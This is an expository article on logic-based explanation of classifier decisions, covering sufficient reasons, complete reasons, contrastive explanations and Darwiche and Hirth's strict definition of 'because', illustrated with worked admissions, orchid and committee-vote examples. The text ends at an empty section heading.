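# When a classifier's decision can be said to be made "because" of one property

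## What counts as a reason for a classifier's decision?

A classifier is a rule that uses a description of a case to assign it to one of a fixed number of classes. Lenders use classifiers to sort loan applications, doctors use them to help with diagnosis, and a university could use one to decide whom to admit. People affected by a decision usually want to know the reason for it, as do those who report on it. A natural answer is "the university admitted her because she passed the entrance exam and has high grades". Her application also contains other facts. Some of them may have made no difference, and some may have been enough to get her in even with poor grades. Whether the answer is true depends on what counts as a reason.

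*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a reason using only elementary logic. The paper treats a classifier as a function that takes facts about an applicant and returns a yes or a no. A reason is a part of the input that is enough to determine the output. This definition applies regardless of how the classifier works inside or whether its decisions are sensible.

### From a learned model to a formula

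If a classifier's inputs take finitely many values and its output is yes or no, some logical formula describes exactly when the answer is yes. This is true even of classifiers that are trained on data and work with numbers, as most in use are. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) explains how to find the formula for the common types of model. One of its examples is a Bayesian network classifier that takes three medical test results, computes the probability that the patient is pregnant, and answers yes if that probability is at least 0.90. A program can turn this classifier into a formula by fixing the test results one after another and merging branches that must end in the same decisions. If one of the first two tests is positive and the other negative, the probability is 0.948 or 0.924, depending on which is positive, but the third test then determines the answer in the same way,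 so the two branches can be merged. The formula for a decision tree is easy to find, because each path from the top of the tree to a "yes" is a list of conditions. The formula joins the conditions on each path with "and" and the paths with "or". A tree that asks about age compares it with only a few thresholds, so age becomes a choice among a few intervals. A random forest is a set of trees that vote, and its formula combines the formulas of the trees by majority. In a neural network whose inputs and neurons are all two-valued, every neuron is a true-or-false function, and combining these functions gives the formula for the network. Researchers have converted networks with hundreds of inputs this way.

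The formula gives the same decision as the model on every possible input, so whatever one proves about the formula also holds for the model. But Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, proved that converting even the simplest Bayesian network classifiers into a decision diagram, the form they use, is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, present a method that is much faster than earlier ones and also handles more than two classes.

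### A small admissions classifier

Darwiche and Hirth illustrate their definitions with a classifier for college admissions, C1, which looks at four facts about an applicant:

- E: passed the entrance exam
- F: is a first-time applicant
- G: has high grades
- W: has work experience

Its formula is

C1 = E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" (possibly both) and ¬ means "not". C1 admits everyone who passed the exam and also has at least one of the three things in the bracket: an earlier application, high grades or work experience. Of the sixteen possible applicants it admits seven and rejects nine.

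E, F, G and W are the *features* of this classifier, its input variables. An *instance* is one complete input, with a value for every feature. Susan, who passed the exam, is applying for the first time, has high grades and has no work experience, is the instance {E, F, G, ¬W}. A *characteristic* is one feature together with the value it has in the instance, so F is a characteristic of Susan's, and ¬F would be a characteristic of someone who has applied before. Characteristics that an instance has together form a *property* of it. Susan has the property {E, G}, for example, and also {F, ¬W}. (Logic textbooks use "literal" for a characteristic and "term" for a property.)

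Some properties guarantee admission. Such a property is an *implicant* of C1: the classifier admits every instance that has it, whatever the remaining features are. {E, ¬F, G} is an implicant, though a wasteful one, since {E, ¬F} already guarantees admission without any help from the grades. A *prime implicant* is an implicant with nothing to spare. Take away any part of it and the guarantee is gone. C1 has three of them:

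{E, ¬F}, {E, G}, {E, W}

Rejections need a list of their own. No rejected applicant has any of these three properties, because C1 would have admitted her if she did. Looking for the reason for a rejection among the implicants of C1 is therefore hopeless. What guarantees a rejection is an implicant of the formula that is true of exactly the rejected applicants, and that formula is the negation of C1:

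¬C1 = ¬E ∨ (F ∧ ¬G ∧ ¬W)

Its prime implicants are {¬E} and {F, ¬G, ¬W}. Failing the exam is enough for a rejection, but an applicant needs more than a passing result to be admitted. Darwiche and Hirth therefore explain a positive decision through the classifier's formula and a negative one through its negation. Here, "the decision's formula" means whichever of the two applies.

### Sufficient reasons

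Prime implicants describe the classifier as a whole, but a reason for a decision about one applicant must be true of her. *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2022) defines a *sufficient reason* for a decision as a property of the instance that is also a prime implicant of the decision's formula.

This makes the search easy for C1, since it only requires crossing out any prime implicants that are not true of the applicant. The second applicant in the example, Greg, passed the exam, has applied before, has low grades and has work experience, so the instance that describes him is {E, ¬F, ¬G, W}.

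| Prime implicant of C1 | Susan {E, F, G, ¬W} | Greg {E, ¬F, ¬G, W} |
|---|---|---|
| {E, ¬F}: passed the exam, applied before | no, first application | yes |
| {E, G}: passed the exam, high grades | yes | no, low grades |
| {E, W}: passed the exam, work experience | no, no work experience | yes |

Susan's admission has one sufficient reason, {E, G}. Greg's has two, {E, ¬F} and {E, W}.

We can check Susan's reason without the list. If we hold E and G fixed and vary F and W, C1 admits all four applicants, because high grades alone satisfy its bracket. Without E, the property also fits applicants with high grades who failed the exam, and C1 rejects all of them. Without G, it also fits a first-time applicant who passed the exam but has neither high grades nor work experience, and C1 rejects her too. So {E, G} is enough for admission, but no smaller part of it is. Greg also needed to pass the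 exam, but either his work experience or his earlier application would then have been enough to get him in.

Rejections work the same way. For the first-time applicant just mentioned, {E, F, ¬G, ¬W}, the only sufficient reason for rejection is {F, ¬G, ¬W}. Her exam result is not part of it, since C1 would reject her whether or not she passed. If she had also failed the exam, there would be two sufficient reasons, {¬E} and {F, ¬G, ¬W}.

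A sufficient reason is a smallest property that guarantees the decision, where "smallest" means that nothing in it is superfluous. Sufficient reasons for the same decision can therefore differ in length. Shih and colleagues use a different admissions classifier with the same four features, in which being a first-time applicant counts in one's favour. For an applicant who has all four features, the sufficient reasons are {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}. The two longer sets also qualify because neither contains {W, G}. A decision can also have many sufficient reasons. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, and for one Republican they found 30 sufficient reasons, the shortest of which contained nine votes.

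A sufficient reason also doesn't have to look like a reason to a person. Darwiche gives the example of a neural network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1, and shows a 16-by-16-pixel image of a 0 that it classifies correctly. Three white pixels are a sufficient reason for this decision, because the network answers "0" for every image in which those three pixels are white, whatever the other 253 contain. This correctly describes the network's behavior but doesn't explain what makes a digit a 0.

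Every decision has at least one sufficient reason. The whole instance guarantees the decision, because only one input has all of its characteristics, and the classifier made its decision on that input. We can remove characteristics one at a time, as long as those that remain still guarantee the decision. There are finitely many characteristics, so this process ends with a property that would no longer guarantee the decision if we removed any one of its characteristics. Removing several would also lose the guarantee, because a property that guarantees a decision still does so when characteristics are added. The remaining property is therefore a sufficient reason.

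The order in which properties are removed can determine which sufficient reason is left. For Greg, removing ¬G and then ¬F leaves {E, W}, while removing ¬G and then W leaves {E, ¬F}. Darwiche and Hirth prove differently that every decision has at least one sufficient reason: a formula is equivalent to all its prime implicants joined with "or", so an instance that satisfies the formula must satisfy at least one of them. The only odd case is a classifier that makes the same decision on everybody, because every property can then be removed and the sufficient reason is empty.

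### Complete reasons

Anyone who reports just one of Greg's sufficient reasons leaves the other out. The *complete reason* for a decision keeps them all. It is the condition that results from joining all the sufficient reasons with "or":

Susan: E ∧ G

Greg: (E ∧ ¬F) ∨ (E ∧ W), or more briefly E ∧ (¬F ∨ W)

The complete reason for Greg's decision is that he passed the exam and has applied before, has work experience, or both. C1's formula also allows high grades as a third alternative, but Greg's complete reason does not include them because he does not have them.

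Darwiche also defines the complete reason in an equivalent way, as the weakest condition (the one true of as many inputs as possible) that is true of the instance, guarantees the decision, and uses only the instance's own characteristics, joined with "and" and "or". Without the restriction to the instance's own characteristics, this condition would be the classifier's formula, so every admitted applicant's explanation would just restate the same rule. With the restriction, Darwiche and Hirth can describe the complete reason as both necessary and sufficient for explaining the decision. In Greg's case, any weaker condition that still guarantees admission would bring in properties he doesn't have, while any stronger one would leave out some property of his that would have got him in.

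Complete reasons also let us compare decisions. Susan does not satisfy Greg's complete reason, since she is a first-time applicant without work experience, but C1 admits her too. Darwiche and Hirth prove that in such a case none of Susan's sufficient reasons can be true of Greg, so C1 admits the two for different reasons. If one were true of Greg, it would be a prime implicant of the same formula and so a sufficient reason for his admission too, and Susan would then satisfy his complete reason.

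Joining the sufficient reasons into one formula loses no information. Darwiche and Hirth's central theorem is that the prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the sufficient reasons, so one can recover {E, ¬F} and {E, W}, and nothing else, from E ∧ (¬F ∨ W) alone. The theorem is not obvious, because a formula can have prime implicants that do not appear in it. In their example, (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z), the property {X, Y} is a prime implicant because X makes the left half true if Z is true, and Y makes the right half true if Z is false. This extra prime implicant arises because Z occurs on one side and ¬Z on the other. A complete reason cannot contain both a characteristic and its opposite, since all its characteristics come from the same instance.

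Every implicant of the complete reason for a decision contains a sufficient reason. To prove this, let R be the complete reason for the decision on an instance α, and let σ be any implicant of R. Let β be an instance that has all the characteristics in σ and differs from α on every feature σ does not mention. Since β satisfies σ, it also satisfies R, so it has all the characteristics in at least one of the sufficient reasons that make up R. Let τ be one such sufficient reason. All the characteristics in τ are also characteristics of α. But β agrees with α only on features that σ mentions, so every characteristic in τ must be in σ.

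Both directions of the theorem follow from this. Suppose first that σ is a prime implicant of R. It contains a sufficient reason τ, which is also an implicant of R. Since no proper part of σ is an implicant of R, σ and τ are the same. Now suppose that τ is a sufficient reason but not a prime implicant of R. Then some proper part of τ is an implicant of R, and that part contains a sufficient reason. So τ has a sufficient reason as a proper part, which contradicts the requirement that nothing in τ be superfluous. Darwiche and Hirth's own proof uses consensus, a textbook rule that produces missing prime implicants by combining a term that contains X with a term that contains ¬X, and a complete reason has no such pair of terms.

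Susan's complete reason is a single property and Greg's is not, and Darwiche and Hirth's rule for the word "because" turns on that difference.

### Where the terms come from

Prime implicants come from research on simplifying logical formulas in the 1950s. In 2018, Shih and colleagues used them to explain the decisions of Bayesian network classifiers, under the name *PI-explanations*. A PI-explanation is a part of the instance such that every instance containing that part gets the same decision, and no smaller part of it has this property. Later that year, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) arrived at the same notion in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Instead of converting the model into a decision diagram, they encoded it as a set of constraints and used a solver to check which feature values could be dropped without affecting the prediction. They tested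 this method on neural networks. The result is called an *abductive explanation* because abduction is reasoning from an observation, here the prediction, to hypotheses that would account for it, here the feature values.

Darwiche and Hirth adopted the term "sufficient reason" in 2020 and introduced the complete reason in the same paper. The terms "abductive explanation", "PI-explanation" and "sufficient reason" are all still in use, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) treats them as one notion.

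The term "necessary reason" has been used in two ways. In 2020 Darwiche and Hirth used it when a decision has only one sufficient reason. Darwiche's later tutorial uses it for what Ignatiev and his co-authors call a *contrastive explanation*, a minimal set of features that can change the decision when given new values. For Greg, {E} and {F, W} are both contrastive explanations.

The definition of the complete reason has itself acquired a second form. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, obtain it from the decision's formula with an operation on single characteristics. For a characteristic x and a formula φ, the operation yields

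∀x·φ = (φ with x true) ∧ (x ∨ (φ with x false))

The new formula is true of the inputs that satisfy φ without depending on the opposite of x. Applying the operation for every characteristic of the instance leaves the inputs that get the same decision only because of characteristics they share with the instance. The formula that describes these inputs is the complete reason. When the decision's formula is a series of "or" clauses joined by "and", as C1 is, the procedure is equivalent to deleting from each clause every characteristic that the instance lacks. For Greg, deleting G leaves E ∧ (¬F ∨ W). For Susan, deleting ¬F and W leaves E ∧ G.

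## When is a decision made "because" of one property?

The classifier C1 admitted Susan because she passed the entrance exam and has high grades. This sentence is true in the strict sense of "because" that Darwiche and Hirth defined in 2020. It means that these two facts were enough to get Susan in, and that no combination of facts about her would have been enough unless it included both.

Darwiche and Hirth say that a classifier makes a decision on an instance "because τ", where τ is a property of that instance, if and only if τ is the complete reason for the decision. They then show that τ is the only sufficient reason. In the longer version of the paper, from 2022, they instead say that a classifier decides "because τ" if τ is the only sufficient reason, and derive that τ is the complete reason. C1's decision on Greg has two sufficient reasons, so neither version allows a "because" statement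 about him.

The two versions always agree. The complete reason is all the sufficient reasons joined with "or", so if τ is the only sufficient reason, it is also the complete reason. Conversely, suppose τ is the complete reason. The sufficient reasons are exactly the prime implicants of the complete reason, so we need to show that τ's only prime implicant is τ itself. If an implicant σ of τ lacked one of τ's characteristics, some input would satisfy σ but have the opposite of that characteristic, and so would not satisfy τ. Every implicant of τ therefore contains all of τ's characteristics, and it is prime only if it contains no others.

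In the 2020 version, "τ is the complete reason" has to mean that τ is logically equivalent to the complete reason, because there are many ways to write the same condition. For example, E ∧ G ∧ (E ∨ W) contains an "or", but it is true of exactly the applicants who have both E and G, so it reduces to E ∧ G. The 2022 version is easier to apply if a list of the sufficient reasons is already available, since it only requires counting them. The 2020 version helps when there are too many to list, because a program can often compute the complete reason without listing them.

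### Four equivalent conditions

There are at least four ways to say that a decision allows a "because" statement:

- The decision has only one sufficient reason.
- The complete reason reduces to a single conjunction.
- The necessary characteristics together guarantee the decision.
- Every contrastive explanation contains exactly one feature.

The argument above shows that a decision has only one sufficient reason exactly when its complete reason reduces to a single conjunction. The other two conditions need more work, but they are often easier to check or explain.

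A *necessary characteristic* for a decision is one that occurs in every sufficient reason. Darwiche and Hirth prove that these are exactly the characteristics that the complete reason implies. Susan's complete reason, E ∧ G, implies both E and G, while Greg's, E ∧ (¬F ∨ W), implies only E. If a decision has just one sufficient reason, every characteristic in it is necessary, and together they guarantee the decision. Conversely, if the necessary characteristics together guarantee the decision, there is only one sufficient reason, because every sufficient reason must contain all of them and anything else would be superfluous. Greg's admission doesn't meet this condition, since he needed to pass the exam but passing it didn't guarantee his admission.

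The condition on contrastive explanations depends on a theorem that links them to sufficient reasons. A contrastive explanation, as a smallest set of features that can change the decision, answers the question "Why not the other decision?", whereas a sufficient reason answers "Why this one?". The answers to these two questions can look unrelated, but Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, showed that they are closely connected. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, states the connection as follows. Say that a set *hits* a collection of sets if it has at least one element in common with each of them. A *minimal hitting set* is one that no longer hits the whole collection if we remove any of its elements. Then the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations,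 and the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. (Here we treat a sufficient reason as a set of features, since the instance already fixes their values.)

To prove this, let α be the instance and S a set of features that we hold at their values in α. We first show that S guarantees the decision exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation, meaning that it contains at least one feature from each. If some contrastive explanation has no feature in S, we can change the decision by changing only that explanation's features, so S does not guarantee the decision. Conversely, if S does not guarantee the decision, some input β agrees with α on S but gets a different decision. The features on which α and β differ all lie outside S, and changing them changes the decision, so they include a contrastive explanation with no feature in S. Sufficient reasons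 are the minimal sets that guarantee the decision, so they are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations.

Changing the features in a set C can change the decision exactly when the features outside C do not guarantee that decision. This is true exactly when every sufficient reason contains at least one feature from C. The smallest such sets are the contrastive explanations.

A decision has a single sufficient reason exactly when each of its contrastive explanations contains only one feature. Suppose {E, G} is the only sufficient reason. A set hits it if it contains E or G, so the minimal hitting sets, which are the contrastive explanations, are {E} and {G}. A longer reason likewise gives one contrastive explanation for each of its features. Conversely, if the contrastive explanations are {E} and {G}, a set must contain both E and G to hit each of them, so {E, G} is the only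 minimal hitting set and the only sufficient reason.

Marques-Silva traces the theorem to Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty devices. Someone diagnosing a device looks for groups of components that cannot all be working, given what the device is doing. Any diagnosis must include at least one component from every such group. Marques-Silva applies this to a classifier's decision by treating each feature as a component that works as long as it keeps its value, and supposing that the decision came out differently. The smallest groups of features that cannot all have kept their values are then the sufficient reasons, and the smallest diagnoses are the contrastive explanations.

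*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the sets are less regular than Susan's. A decision tree separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids using four features: x1 (fragrant flowers), x2 (one or two leaves), x3 (large flowers) and x4 (sympodial growth, in which the plant spreads sideways through new shoots). If a plant has all four features, the tree classifies it as a Cattleya. The table compares this decision with C1's decisions on Susan and Greg.

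| Instance | Sufficient reasons | Necessary characteristics | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan | {E, G} | E, G | {E}, {G} |
| Greg | {E, ¬F}, {E, W} | E | {E}, {F, W} |
| Orchid | {x1, x4}, {x2, x3, x4} | x4 | {x4}, {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} |

Of the three decisions, only Susan's meets all the conditions. One of the orchid's contrastive explanations has a single feature, {x4}, but its other two have two features each, and even one explanation with two features rules out a "because" statement.

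If a classifier makes the same decision about everybody, its only sufficient reason is the empty set. Taken literally, all four conditions then hold, because the empty set guarantees the decision and there is no contrastive explanation that could have the wrong number of features. But the empty set contains no property to name after "because". If C1 admitted all applicants, it would be false that it admitted Susan because of her grades, her exam result or any other property of hers. Marques-Silva avoids the problem by requiring that a classifier make at least two different decisions.

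### Properties with one characteristic and with several

The rule requires a single property, which may consist of several characteristics. Susan's property consists of two, passing the exam and having high grades. Saying "C1 admitted her because she has high grades" would be wrong, since applicants with high grades are not admitted if they failed the exam. Saying "C1 admitted her because she passed the exam, has high grades and is a first-time applicant" would also be wrong. Having all three characteristics guarantees admission, but C1 would have admitted her even if she had applied before.

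A list of every check a decision tree makes can include more than is needed to explain its decision. Marques-Silva discusses a tree that classifies tic-tac-toe boards by checking whether there is an X in certain squares. For one board, the tree checks five squares before it reaches its answer. It finds no X in the centre, top left or bottom left, but finds one in both the bottom right and the top right. The only sufficient reason for the answer is that there is an X in each of the two right-hand corners. The tree gives the same answer for every board with an X in both corners, whatever is in the other three squares.

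Some decisions have a single characteristic as their reason. In Darwiche and Hirth's example, C1 rejects Jackie, who failed the exam, has applied before, has low grades and has work experience ({¬E, ¬F, ¬G, W}). Rejections have two prime implicants, {¬E} and {F, ¬G, ¬W}. Jackie satisfies only the first, so C1 rejects her because she failed the exam. Her low grades are not part of the reason, although they might seem relevant.

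With a single characteristic x, it is enough to establish two facts:

- x guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are.
- Changing x alone reverses the decision.

Together these two facts make {x} the only sufficient reason. It is a sufficient reason because it guarantees the decision and the only smaller set, the empty set, does not. Suppose there were another sufficient reason τ. It could not contain x, because everything else in it would be superfluous. But if τ did not contain x, it would still be true of the instance after we changed x, so the decision would stay the same, which contradicts the second fact. Conversely, if {x} is the only sufficient reason, it guarantees the decision by definition. It is also a contrastive explanation, so changing x reverses the decision.

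Both facts hold in Jackie's case. C1 rejects everyone who fails the exam. If she had passed it, she would have had the same properties as Greg, {E, ¬F, ¬G, W}, and C1 admits him.

Neither fact is enough by itself. Failing the exam also guarantees rejection for a first-time applicant with low grades and no work experience, but C1 would have rejected her even if she had passed, so it did not reject her because she failed. Knowing what would have changed the decision is not enough either. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) describes a loan classifier that accepts applicants who are employed and are either male or own a property. Alice is employed, but she is not male and does not own a property, so the classifier refuses her. It would have accepted her if she had owned a property, but it did not refuse her *because* she owns none, since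 it accepts employed men who own none. The only sufficient reason is that she is not male and does not own a property, so a true "because" statement has to mention both.

Liu and Lorini also relate contrastive explanations to everyday statements about what would have happened. A single characteristic is a contrastive explanation if and only if the decision would have been different had that characteristic been different. Alice's case has two such explanations, her sex and her not owning a property. A statement that changing one characteristic would have changed the decision shows only that this characteristic is necessary, not what else the decision required.

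### What follows from a true "because" statement

If a classifier made a decision "because" of one property, we can infer something about how it would have treated other inputs. What we can infer depends on whether the change to the input is inside the property or outside it, and on how many characteristics change.

By the definition of a sufficient reason, a change outside the property does not affect the decision, but it can make the "because" statement false. If Susan had had work experience, {E, W} would also have been enough to get her in. C1 would still have admitted her, but no longer because of her exam result and grades. Of the four possible applicants with both E and G, Susan is the only one C1 admits *because* of them. The other three have applied before or have work experience, and each of these facts gives them another sufficient reason. Jackie's reason is more stable. Darwiche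 and Hirth point out that C1 would reject her even if she had high grades, because she failed the exam, and failing it would still be the only sufficient reason. She would have had another only if she had been a first-time applicant without work experience.

Changing any one characteristic in the property, and nothing else, reverses the decision. If it did not, the classifier would make the same decision for both values of that feature, so the rest of the instance would guarantee the decision and would include a sufficient reason without that characteristic. This is impossible because the only sufficient reason contains it. Darwiche and Hirth prove this for all necessary characteristics, including those of decisions with several sufficient reasons. Greg, for example, would also have been kept out if he had failed the exam. The proof assumes two-valued features. If a feature has more than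 two values, at least one of the other values reverses the decision, but some may not.

The words "and nothing else" are important here. If Susan had had low grades, C1 would have rejected her, but if she had also applied before, C1 would have admitted her, because {E, ¬F} is enough. The decision stands as long as the property stays the same, whatever else changes, but a single change inside the property is guaranteed to reverse the decision only if everything else about the instance stays the same, including features that are not part of the reason.

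In practice, one can often relax this second requirement. In 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues proposed adding to each contrastive explanation a list of the other features that have to keep their values. With those held fixed, the change reverses the decision whatever values the remaining features take. To find the list, one makes the change and then looks for a sufficient reason for the new decision that includes every changed feature. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that such a reason always exists. The unchanged features in it make up the list.

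For Susan, changing G gives the instance {E, F, ¬G, ¬W}, which C1 rejects for the reason {F, ¬G, ¬W}. Low grades therefore lead to a rejection as long as she remains a first-time applicant without work experience, whatever her exam result. Changing E gives a rejection for the reason {¬E}, so failing the exam leads to a rejection regardless of everything else. Ignatiev and colleagues computed such explanations for 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets with between 7 and 60 features. For classifiers built from many decision trees, the change involved 2.0 features on average, and 8.2 others had to stay the same. For small neural networks, the averages were 2.1 and 20.6. These averages include decisions with several sufficient reasons, but they suggest how many conditions a sentence like "with lower grades she would have been rejected" can leave out.

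If two or more characteristics inside the property change, the "because" statement does not settle what happens. Darwiche and Hirth show this with the classifier

(X ∧ Y ∧ Z) ∨ (¬X ∧ ¬Y ∧ Z)

and the input X, Y, Z. The answer is yes, and the whole input is the only sufficient reason. The table lists every possible change.

| Changed features | New input | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | X, Y, Z | yes |
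| X | ¬X, Y, Z | no |
| Y | X, ¬Y, Z | no |
| Z | X, Y, ¬Z | no |
| X and Y | ¬X, ¬Y, Z | yes |
| X and Z | ¬X, Y, ¬Z | no |
| Y and Z | X, ¬Y, ¬Z | no |
| X, Y and Z | ¬X, ¬Y, ¬Z | no |

Each single change reverses the decision, as it must, and so do most of the larger ones, but changing X and Y together leaves it unchanged. The classifier outputs yes whenever Z is true and X and Y have the same value. A person would probably give that as the reason, but it isn't a property, because a property is a list of values of individual features, and "X and Y are the same" is not the value of any one feature.

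Other classifiers give the opposite result for the same kind of change. In an example from Liu and Lorini, a classifier has two features, p and q, and answers 0 only if both are true. When both are true, {p, q} is the only sufficient reason for the decision, and changing either feature or both reverses it. Someone who knew only that {p, q} was the reason could predict the effect of changing one feature but not the effect of changing both.

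If a decision stays the same after a change to characteristics in the property, all its sufficient reasons are new. Every sufficient reason for the original decision contains every necessary characteristic, and the new input lacks at least one of these, so none of the old reasons is true of it. A new reason can still overlap with an old one. In the X, Y, Z example, the reason for the new decision is {¬X, ¬Y, Z}, which shares Z with an old reason.

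If a classifier decides one instance "because" of a property, then every instance with that property gets the same decision. The "because" statement implies nothing about instances that lack the property. C1 admits three applicants who do not have both E and G, including Greg. It would be a mistake to conclude from Susan's case that C1 admits only people with high grades.

Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call two instances *congruent* if the characteristics they share guarantee the same decision on both. They prove that the instances congruent with a given one are exactly those that satisfy its complete reason. If the complete reason is a single property, an instance is congruent with the original if and only if it has that property. Susan is congruent with the other three applicants who have E and G. She is not congruent with Greg,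 because the only characteristic they share is having passed the exam, which does not guarantee admission.

### "Necessary reason" and "shortest reason"

Two related terms can lead readers to the wrong conclusion about whether a "because" statement is true.

In 2020, Darwiche and Hirth used *necessary reason* only for a decision's single sufficient reason, so "the classifier decided because τ" and "τ is the necessary reason" meant the same thing. In their 2022 version, they do not define the term and refer only to necessary characteristics and the *necessary property*, which is the set of all necessary characteristics.

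Darwiche and Ji call a prime implicate of the complete reason a "necessary reason". An *implicate* of a formula is a list of characteristics joined with "or" that is true whenever the formula is true. It is prime if no shorter part of the list is also an implicate. Greg's complete reason, E ∧ (¬F ∨ W), has the prime implicates E and ¬F ∨ W. Darwiche and Ji prove that necessary reasons are the same as contrastive explanations, which is why {E} and {F, W} appeared in the table above.

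| Decision | Necessary reasons, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) | Necessary reasons, Darwiche and Ji |
|---|---|---|
| Susan's admission | one: {E, G} | two: E; G |
| Greg's admission | none | two: E; ¬F ∨ W |
| Jackie's rejection | one: {¬E} | one: ¬E |

The two meanings coincide for Jackie, as they do whenever the only sufficient reason is a single characteristic. In the 2020 sense, many decisions have no necessary reason, and finding one justifies a "because" statement. But in Darwiche and Ji's sense, every decision has at least one necessary reason unless the classifier always decides the same way, so finding one isn't enough to justify a "because" statement. We can use it instead to work out how to change the decision. With two-valued features, changing every characteristic in one of these necessary reasons, and nothing else, always reverses the decision. With more values, some of the possible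 changes may leave the decision the same, but the new instance is then not congruent with the old one.

The other misleading term is the shortest sufficient reason. Audemard and colleagues look for the shortest reasons partly because short explanations are easier to understand. The orchid's unique shortest reason is fragrant flowers and sympodial growth, {x1, x4}. But it would be false to report that the tree classified the plant as a Cattleya "because it has fragrant flowers and sympodial growth", even if a program had confirmed that no other reason is as short. The report implies that the tree would have decided differently if the flowers had no scent, but the plant's leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth, {x2, x3, x4}, guarantee the same answer without the scent.

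A decision's only sufficient reason can be very long, and in the X, Y, Z example it is the entire input. By Darwiche and Hirth's rule, a "because" statement that lists every characteristic of the instance can be true, even though it may not be much help to the person who asked for an explanation.

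## Why is no "because" statement allowed when there are several sufficient reasons?

C1 admitted Greg, who passed the entrance exam (E), has applied before (¬F), has low grades and has work experience (W). The decision has two sufficient reasons, {E, ¬F} and {E, W}. Darwiche and Hirth therefore allow no sentence of the form "C1 admitted Greg because ...", and the easiest way to see why is to try to complete one.

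"Because he passed the exam and had applied before" gives one of the two sufficient reasons for admitting him. But it also wrongly suggests that C1 would have rejected him if this had been his first application, when passing the exam and having work experience would still have got him in. Similarly, "because he passed the exam and has work experience" wrongly suggests that he needed the work experience, when passing the exam and having applied before would have been enough.

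"Because he passed the exam" avoids this fault, since he did need to pass. But passing was not enough to get him in.

We could also name more facts, as in "because he passed the exam, had applied before and has work experience". This includes everything that helped him, but it wrongly suggests that he needed both the earlier application and the work experience. A list of all four characteristics would also include his low grades, which did not help him, although high grades would have added a third sufficient reason.

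| Property named after "because" | Does it guarantee admission? | Named characteristics that he could not have done without |
|---|---|---|
| {E} | no | E |
| {E, ¬F} | yes | E, but not ¬F |
| {E, W} | yes | E, but not W |
| {E, ¬F, W} | yes | E, but not ¬F or W |
| {E, ¬F, ¬G, W} | yes | E, but not ¬F, ¬G or W |

Greg has sixteen properties, counting the empty one, and the other eleven don't support a "because" statement either. A property guarantees his admission only if it contains E and at least one of ¬F and W, but he would still have been admitted if he had lacked just one of those two. The same problem arises whenever a decision has several sufficient reasons. Any property that guarantees the decision contains a sufficient reason, and each sufficient reason contains at least one characteristic that some other sufficient reason lacks. So every property either fails to guarantee the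 decision or includes a characteristic that the instance could have lacked without changing the decision.

Darwiche and Hirth give a similar justification. When they define "because", they suppose that Greg also has high grades, so his admission has three sufficient reasons, {E, ¬F}, {E, G} and {E, W}. They write that they cannot pinpoint a single property that triggered his admission, and so cannot issue a "because" statement.

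### Why a list of facts cannot replace the "or"

Greg's complete reason is E ∧ (¬F ∨ W). It explains his admission as fully as E ∧ G explains Susan's, but it can't be rewritten without the "or".

No property is equivalent to Greg's complete reason. Two applicants who passed the exam and have low grades can both satisfy the complete reason even if one has applied before and has no work experience, while the other is a first-time applicant with work experience. An equivalent property would have to be true of both, so it could contain only the characteristics they share, E and ¬G. But any such property is also true of a first-time applicant with low grades and no work experience who passed the exam, and she does not satisfy the complete reason.

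Darwiche and Hirth distinguish a *condition* on an instance from a *property* of it. The complete reason is always a condition but only sometimes a property, and their "because" must be followed by a property. The rule excludes Greg's case because his complete reason is not a property, but he still has an exact explanation.

### Reasons that share a core and reasons that do not

Both of Greg's sufficient reasons contain E, so passing the exam is a necessary characteristic. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature as *relevant* if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason and *irrelevant* if it occurs in none. Greg's earlier application and work experience are relevant but not necessary, and his grades are irrelevant.

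Some decisions have no necessary feature. Huang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if at least two of three features have the value 1. Their version also has a fourth feature, which the classifier ignores. The three features are like the votes of three examiners on a thesis that needs two votes to pass. If all three vote yes, the input is (1,1,1) and the sufficient reasons are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. Every vote is relevant, but none is necessary because no vote appears in all three sets.

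The candidate sentences are even worse here than they were for Greg. In "The thesis passed because examiner 1 voted yes", the vote cited was neither sufficient nor necessary. "Because examiners 1 and 2 voted yes" gives a sufficient reason, but the thesis would have passed even if either one had voted no. "Because all three voted yes" suggests that the thesis needed a unanimous vote. Two examiners would have to change their votes to change the result, so the contrastive explanations are the same three pairs as the sufficient reasons.

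If examiner 3 had voted no, {1,2} would have been the only sufficient reason, and it would have been true that the thesis passed because examiners 1 and 2 voted yes. The third yes vote makes this statement false. If a committee needs k yes votes and gets n, every set of k yes votes is a sufficient reason. A nine-member committee that decides by majority needs five. Five yes votes give one sufficient reason, six give six, and nine give 126. By the strict rule, a proposal can be said to pass "because" of particular votes only if it gets exactly as many as it needs.

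Any two of the examiners' sufficient reasons share a vote, even though no vote is in all three. Other decisions have sufficient reasons with nothing in common. For example, if a first-time applicant failed the exam and has low grades and no work experience, C1 rejects her for {¬E} and also for {F, ¬G, ¬W}. In both examples, no single change would reverse the decision. Passing the exam would not have been enough to get this applicant in, and neither would getting better grades, but doing both would have.

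### Darwiche and Hirth's looser "because"

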